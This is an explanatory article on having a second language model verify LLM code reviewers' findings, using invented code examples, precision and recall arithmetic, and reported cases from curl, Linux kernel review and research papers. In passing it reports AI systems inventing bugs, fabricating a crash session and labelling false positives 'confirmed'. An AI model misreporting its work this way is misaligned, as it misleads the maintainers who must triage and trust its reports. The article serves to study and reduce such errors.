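# Using a second language model to verify several reviewers' findings

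## Reviewers, verifiers and the problem of false alarms

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes into use. The reader looks for defects, which are mistakes that make the program crash, give wrong results or let an attacker in. For decades that reader was a colleague. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do much of this reading, on both new changes and old code. They find real defects but also report ones that do not exist, often in the same confident and detailed prose.

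One way to reduce false alarms is to have another model check the reviewers' findings. A *reviewer* is a language model or an agent (a model that can open files and run tools) that searches code and reports findings. A *finding* is a reviewer's claim that a particular place in the code has a particular defect. A *verifier* is a later model call that reads the code and a finding and decides whether to keep the finding.

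### One pull request, ten findings

A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which its maintainers can accept, amend or refuse. In an invented example, a programmer at a web shop proposes the Python function below, which writes a customer's orders to a file for a spreadsheet, one order per line with commas between the fields. The customer chooses the file name and wrote the notes on the orders.

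```python
def export_orders(user, start, end, folder, name):
    """Write the user's orders from start to end, both days
    included, to a file. Return the average order total."""
    rows = db.query(
        "SELECT id, note, total FROM orders "
        "WHERE user_id = ? AND day >= ? AND day < ?",
        (user.id, start, end))
    with open(folder + "/" + name, "w") as f:
        for row in rows:
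            f.write(f"{row.id},{row.note},{row.total}\n")
    return sum(row.total for row in rows) / len(rows)
```

Three reviewers, A, B and C, read the change separately and send in fourteen reports. Some describe the same thing in different words, so a merging step groups them, leaving ten distinct findings. The verifier checks the ten one at a time and keeps four. A person reads those four and decides what to fix.

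| No. | Finding | Reviewers | Is it true? | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders from the last day are missing | A, B | True: the query has `<` where it needs `<=` | Keeps |
| 2 | The function crashes for a customer without orders | A, B, C | True: it divides by zero | Keeps |
| 3 | A file name with `../` in it puts the file outside the folder | B | True | Keeps |
| 4 | A comma in a note shifts the columns | C | True | Drops |
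| 5 | An attacker can smuggle database commands in through the dates | A | False: the dates travel separately from the command | Drops |
| 6 | A customer can export someone else's orders | C | False: the query selects by the logged-in customer's number | Drops |
| 7 | The average fails because the loop has already used up the rows | A, C | False: `db.query` returns a list, which code can read twice | Keeps |
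| 8 | An order without a total causes a crash | B | False: the database refuses such orders | Drops |
| 9 | The file stays open after an error | C | False: the `with` block closes it | Drops |
| 10 | Totals lose cents to rounding | B | False: the shop stores whole cents | Drops |

The fourth column holds the *ground truth*, meaning whether each finding is true, determined independently of the verifier. A false finding is also called a *false positive* or a false alarm.

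*Precision* is the share of reported findings that are true. Four of the reviewers' ten findings are true, so their precision is 40%. The verifier keeps four of the ten, and three of those are true, so the final reader sees a list with a precision of 75%.

*Recall* is the share of the defects present in the code that somebody reports, and to compute it one has to know about the defects that everybody missed. This function has one. A note that begins with an equals sign can run as a formula when someone opens the file in a spreadsheet, and no reviewer noticed. The code therefore has five defects, and the reviewers' recall is four out of five, or 80%. After the verifier it is 60%, because the verifier threw out the finding about commas. Nor could the verifier have won back the fifth defect, since it only judges what it receives. (Two further rates describe the verifier itself: the true-keep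 rate *s*, here three out of four, and the false-keep rate *f*, here one out of six.)

The ground truth is known in an invented example, but in real code somebody has to establish it. A case from November 2026 shows how much the answer depends on exactly what a finding claims. An automated scanner run by the AI company Anthropic sent 45 "security vulnerabilities" in a single mail to curl, a widely used open-source program and library for moving data across the internet. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and a lead developer, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs. The last finding was also wrong, and its proposed repair would have created the weakness it warned about.

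The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct findings, and 91% if anything that needs fixing counts. Stenberg thought the reports were good but that the scanner labeled far too many of them vulnerabilities. He added that curl had recently raised its own bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

### What a false alarm costs

Refuting a false finding takes more work than writing one. To dismiss finding 7, a reader has to leave the pull request, find the file that defines `db.query` and check what it returns. That takes a few minutes in a small shop, but can take much longer in a large C program with decades of history. Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing one report takes from hours to several days, and usually occupies several members of a team of seven experienced maintainers. Most reports turned out not to concern security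 at all.

Because of those hours, curl on 31 January 2026 ended its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. The project hoped that people would stop inventing defects once nobody paid for them. Since April 2019 the bounty had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than 100,000 dollars. Stenberg wrote when announcing the closure that somewhat more than 15% of submissions in earlier years were real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% from 2025. Maintainers therefore went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real vulnerability to reading more than twenty. Stenberg blamed the large number of AI-generated reports, along with human reporters who had grown careless or argued in bad faith. In one AI-written report described in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the faulty function did not exist and the debugging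 session that supposedly showed the crash was made up.

False alarms also do a second kind of harm, which is harder to measure. A developer who meets six false findings for every four true ones has good reason to start skimming, and can then miss real problems. The closest figures concern the volume of code rather than false alarms. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites Faros AI telemetry on 22,000 developers, which shows that the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Faros sells into this market, so the figure should be treated with some caution, but Osmani's explanation is plausible that people could not keep up with reviews and never decided to stop doing them.

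By May 2026, Stenberg found, the curl project was receiving more than one report a day, about double the rate of 2025, and the reports were far better than before. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. The project was still burdened by a large number of mostly accurate reports from tools that could not tell a bug from a vulnerability. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the project began taking reports of low and medium severity in public on 26 October so that more people could share the work, and describes the key maintainers as strained and overloaded.

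On 27 March 2026, HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that had paid rewards for curl and many other open-source projects. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), a paper on filtering AI-generated defect reports, lists this pause alongside the closure of curl's bounty as a result of submissions that overwhelmed triage, the sorting of true reports from false. HackerOne's notice (2026) gives a different reason. It says that AI-assisted research was finding vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects could repair them, and that a fund that gave 80% of its money to discovery and 20% to repair was no longer suitable. It does not cite false reports as a reason. Node.js, a project that makes software for running JavaScript on servers, then paused its own bounty because it had lost this funding (Node.js, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss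 of Funding*).

A good verifier would have spared curl's maintainers much of the work of handling false reports in 2025, but it would do little for a project that has more true findings than its maintainers can fix.

### Why more reviewers bring more of both

In the table, adding reviewers to catch what the first one missed raises recall but lowers precision. Reviewer A alone reports two true findings and two false ones, for 40% recall and 50% precision. Adding B brings the totals to three true and four false (60% recall, 43% precision), and adding C brings them to four true and six false (80% recall, 40% precision).

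The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. A piece of code has a limited number of defects, and every reviewer tends to find the easy ones, so later reviewers repeat more and more of what earlier ones found. The number of possible mistakes about the code has no such limit, so merging duplicates tends to reduce the number of true reports more than the number of false ones.

In the example, a vote that kept only findings reported by at least two reviewers would leave findings 1, 2 and 7. It would lose the security hole in finding 3, which only B saw, and keep a false alarm that A and C both reported.

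Real reviewers differ enough that adding another can be useful. In late August 2026 Stenberg announced that two AI systems, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security, had found nothing further to report in curl. The security company AISLE then ran its own system on curl and submitted 29 reports. Six became CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, according to Fort (2026) in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. This is AISLE's account of its own product, but the six CVEs are real. The maintainers had to assess all 29 reports to identify them.

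### From critics to verifiers

The same trade-off appears inside a single model, as OpenAI found early on. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. To get ground truth, they paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in the code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores as the reward when training CriticGPT.

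The critic caught more of the hidden bugs than human contractors did, though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. It also raised trivial complaints and invented bugs much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

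McAleese and colleagues tried two ways to address the trade-off between finding real bugs and reporting imaginary ones. In the first, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest sum of predicted quality and a bonus for each passage it flagged. A large bonus favoured long critiques, with more real bugs and more imaginary ones, and a small bonus did the reverse. Adjusting the bonus moved the critic along the trade-off but did not remove it.

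The second way was to hand the critique to a human contractor, who could delete comments, edit them or add new ones. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The human-machine pairs caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, a combination that no setting of the dial could achieve. The contractors contributed some judgement about the code that the critic's own scores lacked. The test was easy in some respects, since the code samples were short and none spanned several files.

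A verifier is a model meant to do that contractor's job. By 2025, code-checking tools had begun to treat verification as a separate stage. Agarwal describes one of them, RepoAudit, as a single code-auditing agent with a validator module.

In May 2026 curl received a report produced with Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to the report's note on method, the system had checked every candidate a second time against the source code before recording it. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, was amused by the word "confirmed". After some hours of work, curl's security team concluded that one of the five was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives describing shortcomings that curl's documentation already covered.

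Five findings are a very small sample, and the second check may have removed many bad candidates before anyone at curl saw the list. The same report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg said almost none of them were false positives. But for those three findings, the second check only added the word "confirmed", which did not help the people who had to decide.

The invented pull request has examples of both outcomes. The verifier reads the query behind finding 5 and drops the finding because the dates are sent separately from the command. It keeps finding 7 because two reviewers agree and their explanation sounds plausible, but it never opens `db.query`. The person reading the results can't distinguish that approval from the approval of finding 2, which is true. A verifier's worth depends on whether it mostly adds information about the code or just endorses the reviewers'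 claims.

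## How a verifier handles one finding, step by step

The verifier in the invented pull request kept a false finding because it never opened the file that defines `db.query`. Published procedures guard against this by splitting the check into steps that require the model to look certain things up before it answers. A second invented example, in C, follows one finding through those steps.

```c
10  static void send_receipt(struct customer *c, struct order *o)
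11  {
12      send_mail(c->email, o->text);
13  }

30  void finish_order(struct order *o)
31  {
32      save_order(o);
33      struct customer *c = find_customer(o->customer_id);
34      if (c == NULL)
35          return;               /* guest order: no receipt */
36      send_receipt(c, o);
37  }
```

In C, a pointer holds the memory address of some data, or `NULL` if there is no data. A program that reads through a null pointer (a *null dereference*) usually crashes. This shop accepts guest orders, for which `find_customer` returns `NULL`. A reviewer reports that `send_receipt` uses `c` on line 12 without checking it, that `find_customer` can return `NULL`, and that a guest order will therefore crash the server. The first two claims are true, but the third is false because `finish_order` returns on line 35, before it calls `send_receipt`.

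### Merging duplicates

Verifying each finding costs money. Anthropic says a run of its Code Review service costs 15 to 25 dollars on average, and that the price rises with the number of issues that need verification. Merging reports of the same defect before verification saves some of this money. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, which reviews changes to the Linux kernel, merges first. Seven stages look for different kinds of problems, an eighth merges their concerns, a ninth compares these with concerns that earlier stages dismissed, and a tenth verifies what is left. Anthropic's service verifies before it merges, which takes more calls but gives each report its own check.

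A bad merge can lose a true finding before anyone has examined it. Suppose a second reviewer reports that `c->email` on line 12 can be null, because customers who signed up by phone have no address. This report has the same line and type of crash as the first, so a merging step may combine the two and keep only the first text. The verifier then refutes the claim about `c`, and the claim about `c->email`, which may well be true, disappears with it. This happened in tests described in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), where the tool lost three known vulnerabilities late in the process. It dropped one while consolidating findings and misjudged the other two.

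One precaution is to record what went into each merged report. In the June 2026 version of *c-review*, a public tool from the security company Trail of Bits for reviewing C and C++ code, the report that was kept listed the other names and locations of the reports merged into it.

Merging can also miss duplicates. The documentation of the November version, Trail of Bits' *C/C++ Security Review*, warns that two reports of the same bug may not merge if one agent gives the full file path and another a short one. The verifier then checks the bug twice and may return two different verdicts.

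### Choosing what the verifier sees

The smallest input is the diff, the lines that the pull request changes. If the pull request changed only `send_receipt`, the diff contains line 12 but not the check on line 34, and a verifier given only the diff can't refute the finding. It needs the surrounding code, which may be far from the change. *c-review* therefore set separate scopes for reporting and reading. Its reviewers could report defects only inside the folder under audit, but both reviewers and judges could read callers and build settings anywhere in the project.

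The verifier also needs the reviewers' claim. Their reasoning can save time by naming the relevant functions, but it can also lead the verifier to trace the code the same way they did, which in this example means going from `find_customer` straight to line 12 and skipping the caller. The verifier can learn something about how the finding arose from the number of reviewers who agree, but nothing about line 34.

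*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much a model's verdicts depend on seeing the source material. It used seven public datasets of text, rather than code, with known errors. The same model judged each item twice under the same instructions, once with the source and once without it. The judges in the main comparison were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

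The part closest to a verifier's job used 1,100 claims, each paired with a document, and the judge had to decide whether the document supported the claim. A verifier similarly checks a finding against code. The researchers scored the judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims rejected and the share of supported claims accepted. In terms of the true-keep rate *s* and the false-keep rate *f*, this is (*s* + 1 − *f*) / 2. A coin toss scores 0.5, and the verifier in the invented pull request scores about 0.79.

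The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, only slightly better than chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The share of supported claims wrongly rejected fell from 43% to 15%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using a better model did not make up for the missing document.

One of their cases resembles finding 7. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not say. The answer was fluent and careful, and the judge found nothing wrong with it when asked three times without the passages. When given the passages, the judge pointed to a price range in the first one, which showed that the answer was false.

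Giving the judge more text did not always help. In a test on answers to questions, the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source, and 20.9 with a wrong document of the same kind and length. In another test, the judge saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, with slightly more false alarms. When it saw everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

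This suggests that, for a verifier of code, finding the right few lines matters more than loading the whole project. Those lines can be hard to find. The report on line 12 names `send_receipt` and `find_customer`, so a search for code that resembles the report will turn up those two functions. But it may miss `finish_order`, the function that refutes the report, because the report never mentions it.

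An extra text can lead the judge to rely less on the source. On news summaries, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769 with the original article, but only 0.618 when it also saw a correct summary by a human writer. It began to reject true sentences that the human summary left out. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge compared the two summaries because that was easier than searching the article. A reviewer's explanation might affect a verifier in the same way, although the experiment did not include one.

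The results carry over to code only in part. In these datasets, the evidence was usually in a single document that the researchers supplied, whereas a verifier may have to find its evidence across many files. The source barely helped on summaries of long documents (0.689 without it, 0.700 with it). Several of the more detailed results, including the one about 11% of the source, come from a single run on one dataset. The researchers wrote down 83 numerical predictions in advance and tested 81 of them, but only 32 met the bar they had set. The main contrast is much better supported, since the document helped in all eleven collections from which the 1,100 claims came.

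### Restating the claim

A finding is often a warning about a place in the code ("possible null dereference on line 12") rather than a claim that someone could disprove. Trail of Bits' *False Positive Check*, a set of instructions for AI agents that verify suspected security bugs, therefore starts by having the agent restate the bug in its own words: the exact claim, the supposed cause, the input that triggers it, the damage, and what an attacker must already be able to do. According to the instructions, the agent can rule out half of all false positives at this step because the claim no longer makes sense when restated. That figure is a rule of thumb from practice, not a measurement.

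Restated in this way, the finding about receipts becomes a chain of four links:

1. A guest places an order.
2. `find_customer` returns `NULL`.
3. `finish_order` passes that `NULL` to `send_receipt`.
4. Line 12 reads through it and the server crashes.

The third link is false, and the reviewer never stated it in the report. Writing out the chain identifies the line the verifier needs to look for.

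The verifier risks changing the reviewer's claim when restating it. If it turns "crashes the server" into "lets an attacker run code", it may drop a real bug because the exaggerated version is false. It should also restate only the claim and work from the original code. When Kumar and colleagues had a judge first restate the source in its own words, accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

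### Tracing the path and looking for a guard

The verifier now follows the chain through the code. For a security bug, it usually starts where outside data enters the program and ends at the line that does the harm. For the null dereference, it is quicker to start at line 12 and work backwards through every function that calls `send_receipt`. That function is declared `static` on line 10, so code in other files cannot call it by name. The verifier searches this file and finds one call, on line 36.

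At each step the verifier looks for a *guard*, a check or precondition that keeps the dangerous value from arriving. The two ways of working lead to different verdicts on the same finding:

- A verifier with only the report would answer something like: "Keep. `find_customer` can return `NULL`, and `send_receipt` uses the result without a check. A guest order will crash the server." It has repeated the report in fresh words.
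- A verifier that reads the caller would answer: "Drop. Line 34 tests `c` for `NULL` and line 35 returns. The only call to `send_receipt` is on line 36, after that test."

The second answer depends on the guarded caller being the only caller. If the file also had a function `resend_receipt` that called `send_receipt` without a check, the finding would be true, and a verifier that stopped at the first guarded caller would dismiss a real crash. The verifier can also miss calls through pointers, because a search for the function's name may not find them.

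*False Positive Check* has a longer procedure for cases that are hard to trace: paths across three or more modules, timing-dependent bugs, and logic errors in code without a clear specification. It also lists excuses the agent must not accept from itself, such as that similar code elsewhere was vulnerable. Anthropic's documentation suggests that teams require a file and line for every claim about behaviour, "not an inference from naming". Such an inference may have caused the error in finding 7, since in many Python libraries a function called `query` would return something that code can read only once.

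A guard can protect against a null pointer without testing for null. In late 2025 an AI reviewer warned that a pointer called `user` could be null in a proposed change to the Linux kernel's networking code. A human maintainer, Simon Horman, looked at the warning and could not rule it out. Gorski (2025), who wrote the change, explained on the kernel mailing list that the pointer could be null at that point, but that the next condition filtered out every such case. That condition checks whether two network ports belong to the same bridge, and a port can only join a bridge if it has a network device, which is what `user` points to.

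Mason (2025), who maintains the instructions for that AI reviewer, reproduced the false alarm and rewrote the part on null pointers that other checks protect. Mason thought the case was at the limit of what the model, a version of Claude, could work out generically, and was still trying to make it handle the change consistently. Mason could have added specific knowledge about networking, but wanted to avoid patching the instructions for each new false alarm. Models have improved since then, but the example still shows why searching for `if (c == NULL)` is not enough.

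The opposite mistake is to accept a guard that does not hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) reports how often models wrongly dismissed warnings for any reason. The test used 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers from static analysis (programs that examine code without running it). Of these warnings, 40 were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it missed 11 to 18 of the 40 (27.5% to 45%), depending on the method.

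The paper's own system, EVIDENT, has the model only pick out the relevant code and build a small frame around it. A precise analysis program then decides whether the error is possible. EVIDENT removed 49% to 64% of the 160 false alarms, depending on the model, and lost none of the confirmed bugs. The methods that left the decision to GPT-5.5 removed more false alarms and had slightly higher overall accuracy. In doing so, they discarded real bugs, which has little effect on overall accuracy when four out of five warnings are false.

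### Returning a verdict

Finally, the verifier returns one of three answers (keep, drop or undecided) with the lines that support it. *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, gives its validator detailed rules for this step. The model must point to concrete code to reject a finding. If the line number is wrong, the model should correct it rather than reject the finding. The model also must not reject a finding only because it failed to build a proof of concept, which is a test or program that triggers the defect. It can still confirm such a finding by reasoning, but at low confidence.

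Requiring the verifier to cite evidence seems to help. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and made the judge cite one for each error it reported, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many real errors as before. A program can check that a cited line exists and contains what the verifier quotes, but deciding whether one line of code really protects another still takes judgement.

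*RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of hardware designs, recommends asking the model for its reasoning before its verdict and calls this the largest improvement observed. This is probably because a language model generates text in order, so any reasons it gives after "keep" can defend that verdict but not change it.

However, asking for more explanation can also cause errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had models judge whether short programs met their requirements. On one set of exercises, asking GPT-4o, an older model, for an explanation reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. A verifier with the same tendency would accept more false findings, because it would see defects in correct code.

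A verdict can also be lost because of its format. The validator in *PROBE* must give its verdict in a fixed machine-readable format, and the software silently discards anything written as ordinary prose. A pipeline therefore needs a rule for findings that come back without a verdict.

### Four choices in the design

**Confirm or refute.** A model told to confirm the finding looks for support, and the code above offers plenty, since `find_customer` does return `NULL` and line 12 has no check. A model told to refute it looks for the guard, but may cite one that does not work. *PROBE* tells its validator not to lean towards rejection, while *False Positive Check* requires a devil's advocate review because language models tend to report too many bugs and overrate them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* concludes from its experiments that prompt design works as "a bias control mechanism rather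 than a guaranteed accuracy booster". If that holds for verifiers, a change of wording that removes more false findings will often remove more true ones too, so a team has to measure both.

A finding without a verdict must be either kept or dropped. The June version of *c-review* kept such findings and labelled them likely true positives. Dropping them would save a human from reading the doubtful cases but could discard real defects. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, thought that Mason's instructions for kernel review had at first leaned heavily towards avoiding false alarms and so missed real problems, but added that there were no hard data on this.

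By November, Trail of Bits had removed the false-positive judge from its C and C++ tool. The tool now reports every finding with a warning that some will be wrong, and the agent may not filter the list on its own. Users can still verify a single finding with the separate *False Positive Check*.

A verifier can check findings one at a time or in a batch. Batching takes less reading because the model reads the shared code only once, but it may examine the first few findings properly and skim the rest. *False Positive Check* lists "rapid analysis of remaining bugs" as an excuse the verifier should reject. It restates all the claims together, since that is quick, but verifies each bug separately. It then reviews the whole set again, because two weaknesses that are harmless alone may together allow an attack. This seems a sensible compromise, though it is based on experience, not on a comparison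 of the two methods.

**One verdict or a vote.** Asking several times helps only if the answers go wrong on different findings. Suppose each call wrongly drops 10% of the true findings and correctly drops 70% of the false ones, and that the errors are independent. The rule for combining the calls then makes a large difference:

| Rule | True findings lost | False findings removed |
|---|---|---|
| One call decides | 10% | 70% |
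| Majority of three calls | 3% | 78% |
| Either of two calls can drop the finding | 19% | 91% |

A majority vote improves both figures, while a veto removes more findings, whether correct or not. If the calls always make the same mistakes, all three rules give the same result as a single call. Repeated calls to one model with the same input are probably closer to that case, and *RTLReviewBench* advises combining different models rather than asking one model again.

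### Refute-or-Promote, a published protocol

Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* combines many of these choices in a protocol with public rules. Agents argue for and against each candidate, Agarwal's term for a finding that has not yet passed every check. The reviewers that propose candidates must also say why each one might not be exploitable, and later reviewers learn which earlier candidates failed and why. Four stages follow.

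| Stage | Who examines the candidate | What they receive | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One agent argues that the defect is real, two try to disprove it | The two opponents get the claim without the advocate's reasoning | It survives if neither opponent refutes it from the code and the advocate shows a plausible attack |
| B | Two advocates and three opponents, one of them a stronger model | On each side, one agent gets a full summary of the work so far and one starts cold; the stronger model gets a selective summary | A coordinating agent weighs both sides |
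| C | Agents that run the code and reassess severity | The surviving candidate | Confirmed candidates advance; well-argued ones without confirmation advance with a flag |
| D | One or more agents from another model family | A short summary and the places to start reading | A partial refutation sends the candidate back to an earlier stage |

The agents that get only the claim can still read the code, but they don't see an advocate's argument for the claim, so they have to find the relevant lines themselves. Agarwal gives more weight to a different conclusion from an agent that started without seeing the summary than to agreement among agents that have all read it. Running code in stage C became compulsory after agents endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. People still choose the targets and review the final findings, and they can overrule the agents.

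Over 31 days and seven targets, the protocol removed about 135 of about 171 candidates (79%). Most of the rules were developed during that work, so the early campaigns did not follow the final versions. Agarwal applied the finished protocol more uniformly in two later campaigns, on the colour-management library lcms2 and the encryption library wolfSSL, where it removed 25 of 30 candidates (83%).

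These figures measure how many candidates the filter removed, but not whether it removed the right ones. A program that deleted 25 of the 30 candidates at random would have the same removal rate. If five of the 30 were true, the precision of the remaining list could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Careless reviewers who propose a lot of nonsense also raise the removal rate, even if the filter has not changed.

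Calculating the precision would require an independent verdict on each of the 36 or so survivors. Some have one, since Agarwal lists four CVEs and eight security-related fixes that maintainers merged without a CVE. Agarwal did not measure recall, which would require the same verdicts for the discarded candidates. At least one discarded candidate was real. In the lcms2 campaign, the agents unanimously rejected an integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too large for its storage) because triggering it seemed to need a file of at least 174 megabytes. After human intervention, an agent with a different task found a way to trigger it with 4.8 kilobytes, and it became CVE-2026-41254.

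Agarwal also estimates that stage A removed about 63% of the candidates and stage B about 42% of the rest. One person made these estimates after the fact by assigning each removal to a stage, and nobody checked the assignments. The two percentages imply about 134 removals, which would leave roughly one for stages C and D, but Agarwal attributes about five to stage D alone. Rounding and the merging of several campaigns may explain the difference.

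Even exact figures would not show what each stage contributes. Stage A runs first, so it gets the easy cases, which stage B or a single ordinary verifier might have removed just as well. Agarwal did not run an *ablation*, which would repeat the protocol with one stage missing to measure the difference. The agents that see only the claim are the protocol's most distinctive feature and may be the reason it works, but without an ablation, readers cannot use the published figures to separate their effect from that of reading the code five more times.

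## What a filter that can only remove findings gains and loses

Two rates show whether a verifier removes the right findings. The *true-keep rate*, *s*, is the share of true findings it keeps, and the *false-keep rate*, *f*, is the share of false findings it keeps. If the verifier is a *one-directional filter*, meaning it can remove findings but not add any, these two rates are enough to work out its effect on precision and recall.

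### The odds rule

Suppose the reviewers report *T* true findings and *F* false ones. The odds that a finding picked at random is true are then *T* to *F*. The verifier keeps *sT* of the true findings and *fF* of the false ones, so the odds for a kept finding are

odds after = *sT* / *fF* = (*T* / *F*) × (*s* / *f*) = odds before × *s* / *f*

In the web-shop example, the odds before filtering were 4 to 6. The verifier had *s* = 3/4 and *f* = 1/6, so *s*/*f* was 4.5. Multiplying the odds by 4.5 gives 18 to 6, or 3 to 1, the same as the 75% precision in the first section.

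Precision therefore rises only if *s* is greater than *f*. A verifier that agrees with every finding has *s* = *f* = 1 and changes nothing. One that keeps a random 90% of findings also leaves precision unchanged on average, but it loses a tenth of the true ones.

The verifier can't change the number of defects in the code, so the filter multiplies recall by *s*. Since *s* is at most 1, recall can never rise.

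This assumes that each defect reaches the verifier as a single finding. If two reports of one defect arrive separately, as they can in Anthropic's service, the defect has two chances to be kept. With independent errors, a true-keep rate of 0.9 for each report becomes 0.99 for the defect. Duplicate reports also make a false claim more likely to be kept, raising an *f* of 0.3 to 0.51.

### One hundred findings

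In this example, a program has 50 defects, and the reviewers report 100 findings, 40 true and 60 false. The verifier keeps 90% of the true findings (*s* = 0.9) and 30% of the false ones (*f* = 0.3), which leaves 36 true and 18 false. Precision rises from 40% to 66.7%, and recall falls from 80% to 72%.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.69. The table gives the same calculation for verifiers that don't distinguish true findings from false ones, and for reviewers who find the same 40 defects but report 760 false findings.

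| Reviewers' findings | Verifier | True kept | False kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 true, 60 false | None, or *s* = *f* = 1 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |
| 40 true, 60 false | *s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3 | 36 | 18 | 66.7% | 72% | 0.69 |
| 40 true, 60 false | *s* = *f* = 0.9 | 36 | 54 | 40% | 72% | 0.51 |
| 40 true, 760 false | None | 40 | 760 | 5% | 80% | 0.09 |
| 40 true, 760 false | *s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3 | 36 | 228 | 13.6% | 72% | 0.23 |

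In the last two rows, 5% of the findings are true, roughly the share that curl's bug bounty had fallen to by 2025. The verifier is as good as before and removes 532 false findings, but six out of seven of the findings it keeps are still false. To reach a precision of 66.7% without losing more true findings, it would have to keep only 18 of the 760 false ones, an *f* of about 0.024. A verifier that works well with careful reviewers can therefore look poor with careless ones.

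A filter can have *s* above *f* and still not be worthwhile. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model, GLM-4, on reports from Burp Suite, a program that attacks a website with prepared inputs and checks the responses. The test used two training applications with deliberate security holes and 200 test cases, 87 of which were real vulnerabilities. Burp Suite reported 70 of the 87, along with 21 false alarms. For each report, the system sent the request again and collected a new response, and GLM-4 then judged the report.

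With the researchers' best instructions, GLM-4 kept 54 of the 70 true reports (*s* = 0.77) and 11 of the 21 false ones (*f* = 0.52). Precision rose from 77% to 83%, but recall fell from 80% to 62% and F1 from 0.79 to 0.71.

The results behind these averages also varied widely by type of vulnerability. All ten false alarms that the model removed were reports of SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into a program's input. But the model kept only 5 of the 18 true reports of that type, because a database error message can follow either a real injection or a harmless input that happens to contain a piece of SQL. For two other types, it kept all 36 true reports and all 5 false ones. For cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, it removed 3 of 16 true reports and none of the 4 false ones, so precision fell.

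The estimates are very rough because there were only 21 false alarms. Sun and colleagues give a 95% interval of 19% to 76% for the share removed. Anyone who measures *s* and *f* should still do so separately for each kind of defect if the sample is large enough.

### What a missed defect has to cost

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which rarely matches what mistakes cost. Suppose that each false alarm costs the reader 1 unit and each missed defect costs *C* units. Then the filter is better than reading every finding if

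*C* < (*F* / *T*) × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*)

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms the filter removes for each true finding it loses. In the example it is 42 / 4, or 10.5. If missing a defect is more than 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the team should read all 100 findings itself.

There is also a lower limit, because a team can save itself trouble by ignoring the reviewers altogether. The filter is better than that only if

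*C* > (*F* / *T*) × *f* / *s*

This is the number of false alarms kept for each true finding kept, here 18 / 36, or 0.5. The verifier is therefore the best of the three options when *C* is between 0.5 and 10.5. If *s* = *f*, the verifier doesn't discriminate between true findings and false alarms, both limits equal *F*/*T*, and no value of *C* makes using it better than both reading everything and reading nothing.

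With 760 false findings, the range runs from 6.3 to 133. The filter is worth using over a much wider range than before, even though its list looks much worse. In the test by Sun and colleagues, the model lost 16 true reports to remove 10 false ones, so the upper limit was 0.625. The filter would only have been worth using for a team that minded a false alarm more than a missed vulnerability.

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to single findings. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the aim for its code reviewer as maximising

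P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a true finding saves ten hours, checking any finding takes one hour, and a false alarm does another hour's worth of damage, a finding is worth reporting when its probability of being true exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. The formula also allows for true findings that nobody needs. A correct comment about a typo in a private notebook may take more attention than it is worth, in which case removing it loses nothing.

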